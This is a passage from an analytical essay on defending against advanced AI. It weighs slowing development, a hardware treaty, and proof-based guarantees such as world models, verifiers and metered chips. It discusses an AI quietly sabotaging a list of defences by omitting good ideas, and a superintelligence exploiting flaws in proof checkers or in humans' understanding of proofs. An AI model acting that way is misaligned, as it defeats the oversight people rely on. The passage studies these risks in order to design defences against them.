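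Tom Davidson replies that human experts could draw up their own list of promising defences and compare it with the AI's. It would be suspicious if the AI had left out a good idea. Kokotajlo doubts this would settle anything, because people would struggle to tell sabotage from a reasonable difference of opinion. He seems right about new technologies that only an advanced AI understands. Telling the two apart is less of a problem for defences that people can build and check now, which is a good reason to finish them before advanced AI exists.

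### Slowing development to gain time

Others want to slow the agents' development so that defenders have time to catch up. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group would slow research, require more transparency from AI companies, and spread power among more companies and countries.

The best argument for a delay until 2040 is that the adaptation buffer is too short for the most valuable defences. The delay would leave time to rewrite old software, rebuild voltage controls and test the results. It would also give people longer to look for leverage points that nobody has found yet.

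Buterin also favours slowing down, and says superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three. He suggests a treaty on the most advanced hardware. Countries could use some of the security technology that protects hardware from attackers to check each other's compliance, so work on defence would make the treaty easier to enforce.

A delay might bring little benefit if nobody uses it, as Spain's slowness in changing its voltage rules suggests. An agreement among only some developers would also give the others a chance to catch up or move ahead. Buterin worries in particular that military projects would demand exemptions.

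In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) think the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster however AI develops. Their strategy doesn't involve winning the AI race or restricting its pace, which makes it easier to adopt without an international agreement. But it has no obvious way to close the gap if preparation takes longer than AI development.

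### Guarantees based on proof

None of these positions guarantees bounded impact. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro try to provide such a guarantee in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Their central point is that even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically impossible. They propose that AI systems write software with a proof that it meets human requirements, and that people run it only if a simple proof checker accepts the proof. They would extend this to hardware, with chips that run only approved programs and DNA synthesizers that won't make dangerous sequences. A chip could also stop working unless it kept receiving permission, which would build metering into the hardware.

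*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes three components that such a guarantee would need. A *world model* represents mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. At PocketOS, the world model could describe Railway's storage system, and the specification could say that no command may make live data unrecoverable.

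The best argument for this approach is that a proof covers actions nobody has thought of, as long as the world model describes their effects correctly.

Critics mainly target that condition. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that nobody has good enough models of the physical world, or good enough measurements to put into them, to support strong guarantees about AI. Proving that a DNA sequence can't harm anyone would require an extraordinarily detailed model of the human body. Dickson also doubts that AI will solve this problem soon. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the world model is difficult to build, and they allow it to include uncertainty about what will happen. But if the model leaves out a leverage point, as with the unnoticed sixth point, the proof doesn't cover it.

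Thane Ruthenis, another commenter on Kokotajlo's page, suggests that a superintelligence might exploit errors in the proof checker, or in people's understanding of what it had proved. He is discussing tools an AI might offer people as part of a deal, but the concern also applies to proofs an AI writes about itself. Engineers can keep a checker short and compare several independent ones. Misunderstandings are harder to rule out, as VERT's approval of a faulty Rust translation showed.

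Proofs are more realistic for small parts of the problem. A meter is a fairly short program with a clear specification, so engineers could try to prove that it never approves a request that would take an agent over its cap. They would need to model the computer that runs the meter, not the whole world. Such a proof would make R in the formula reliable, but only for resources that pass through the meter.
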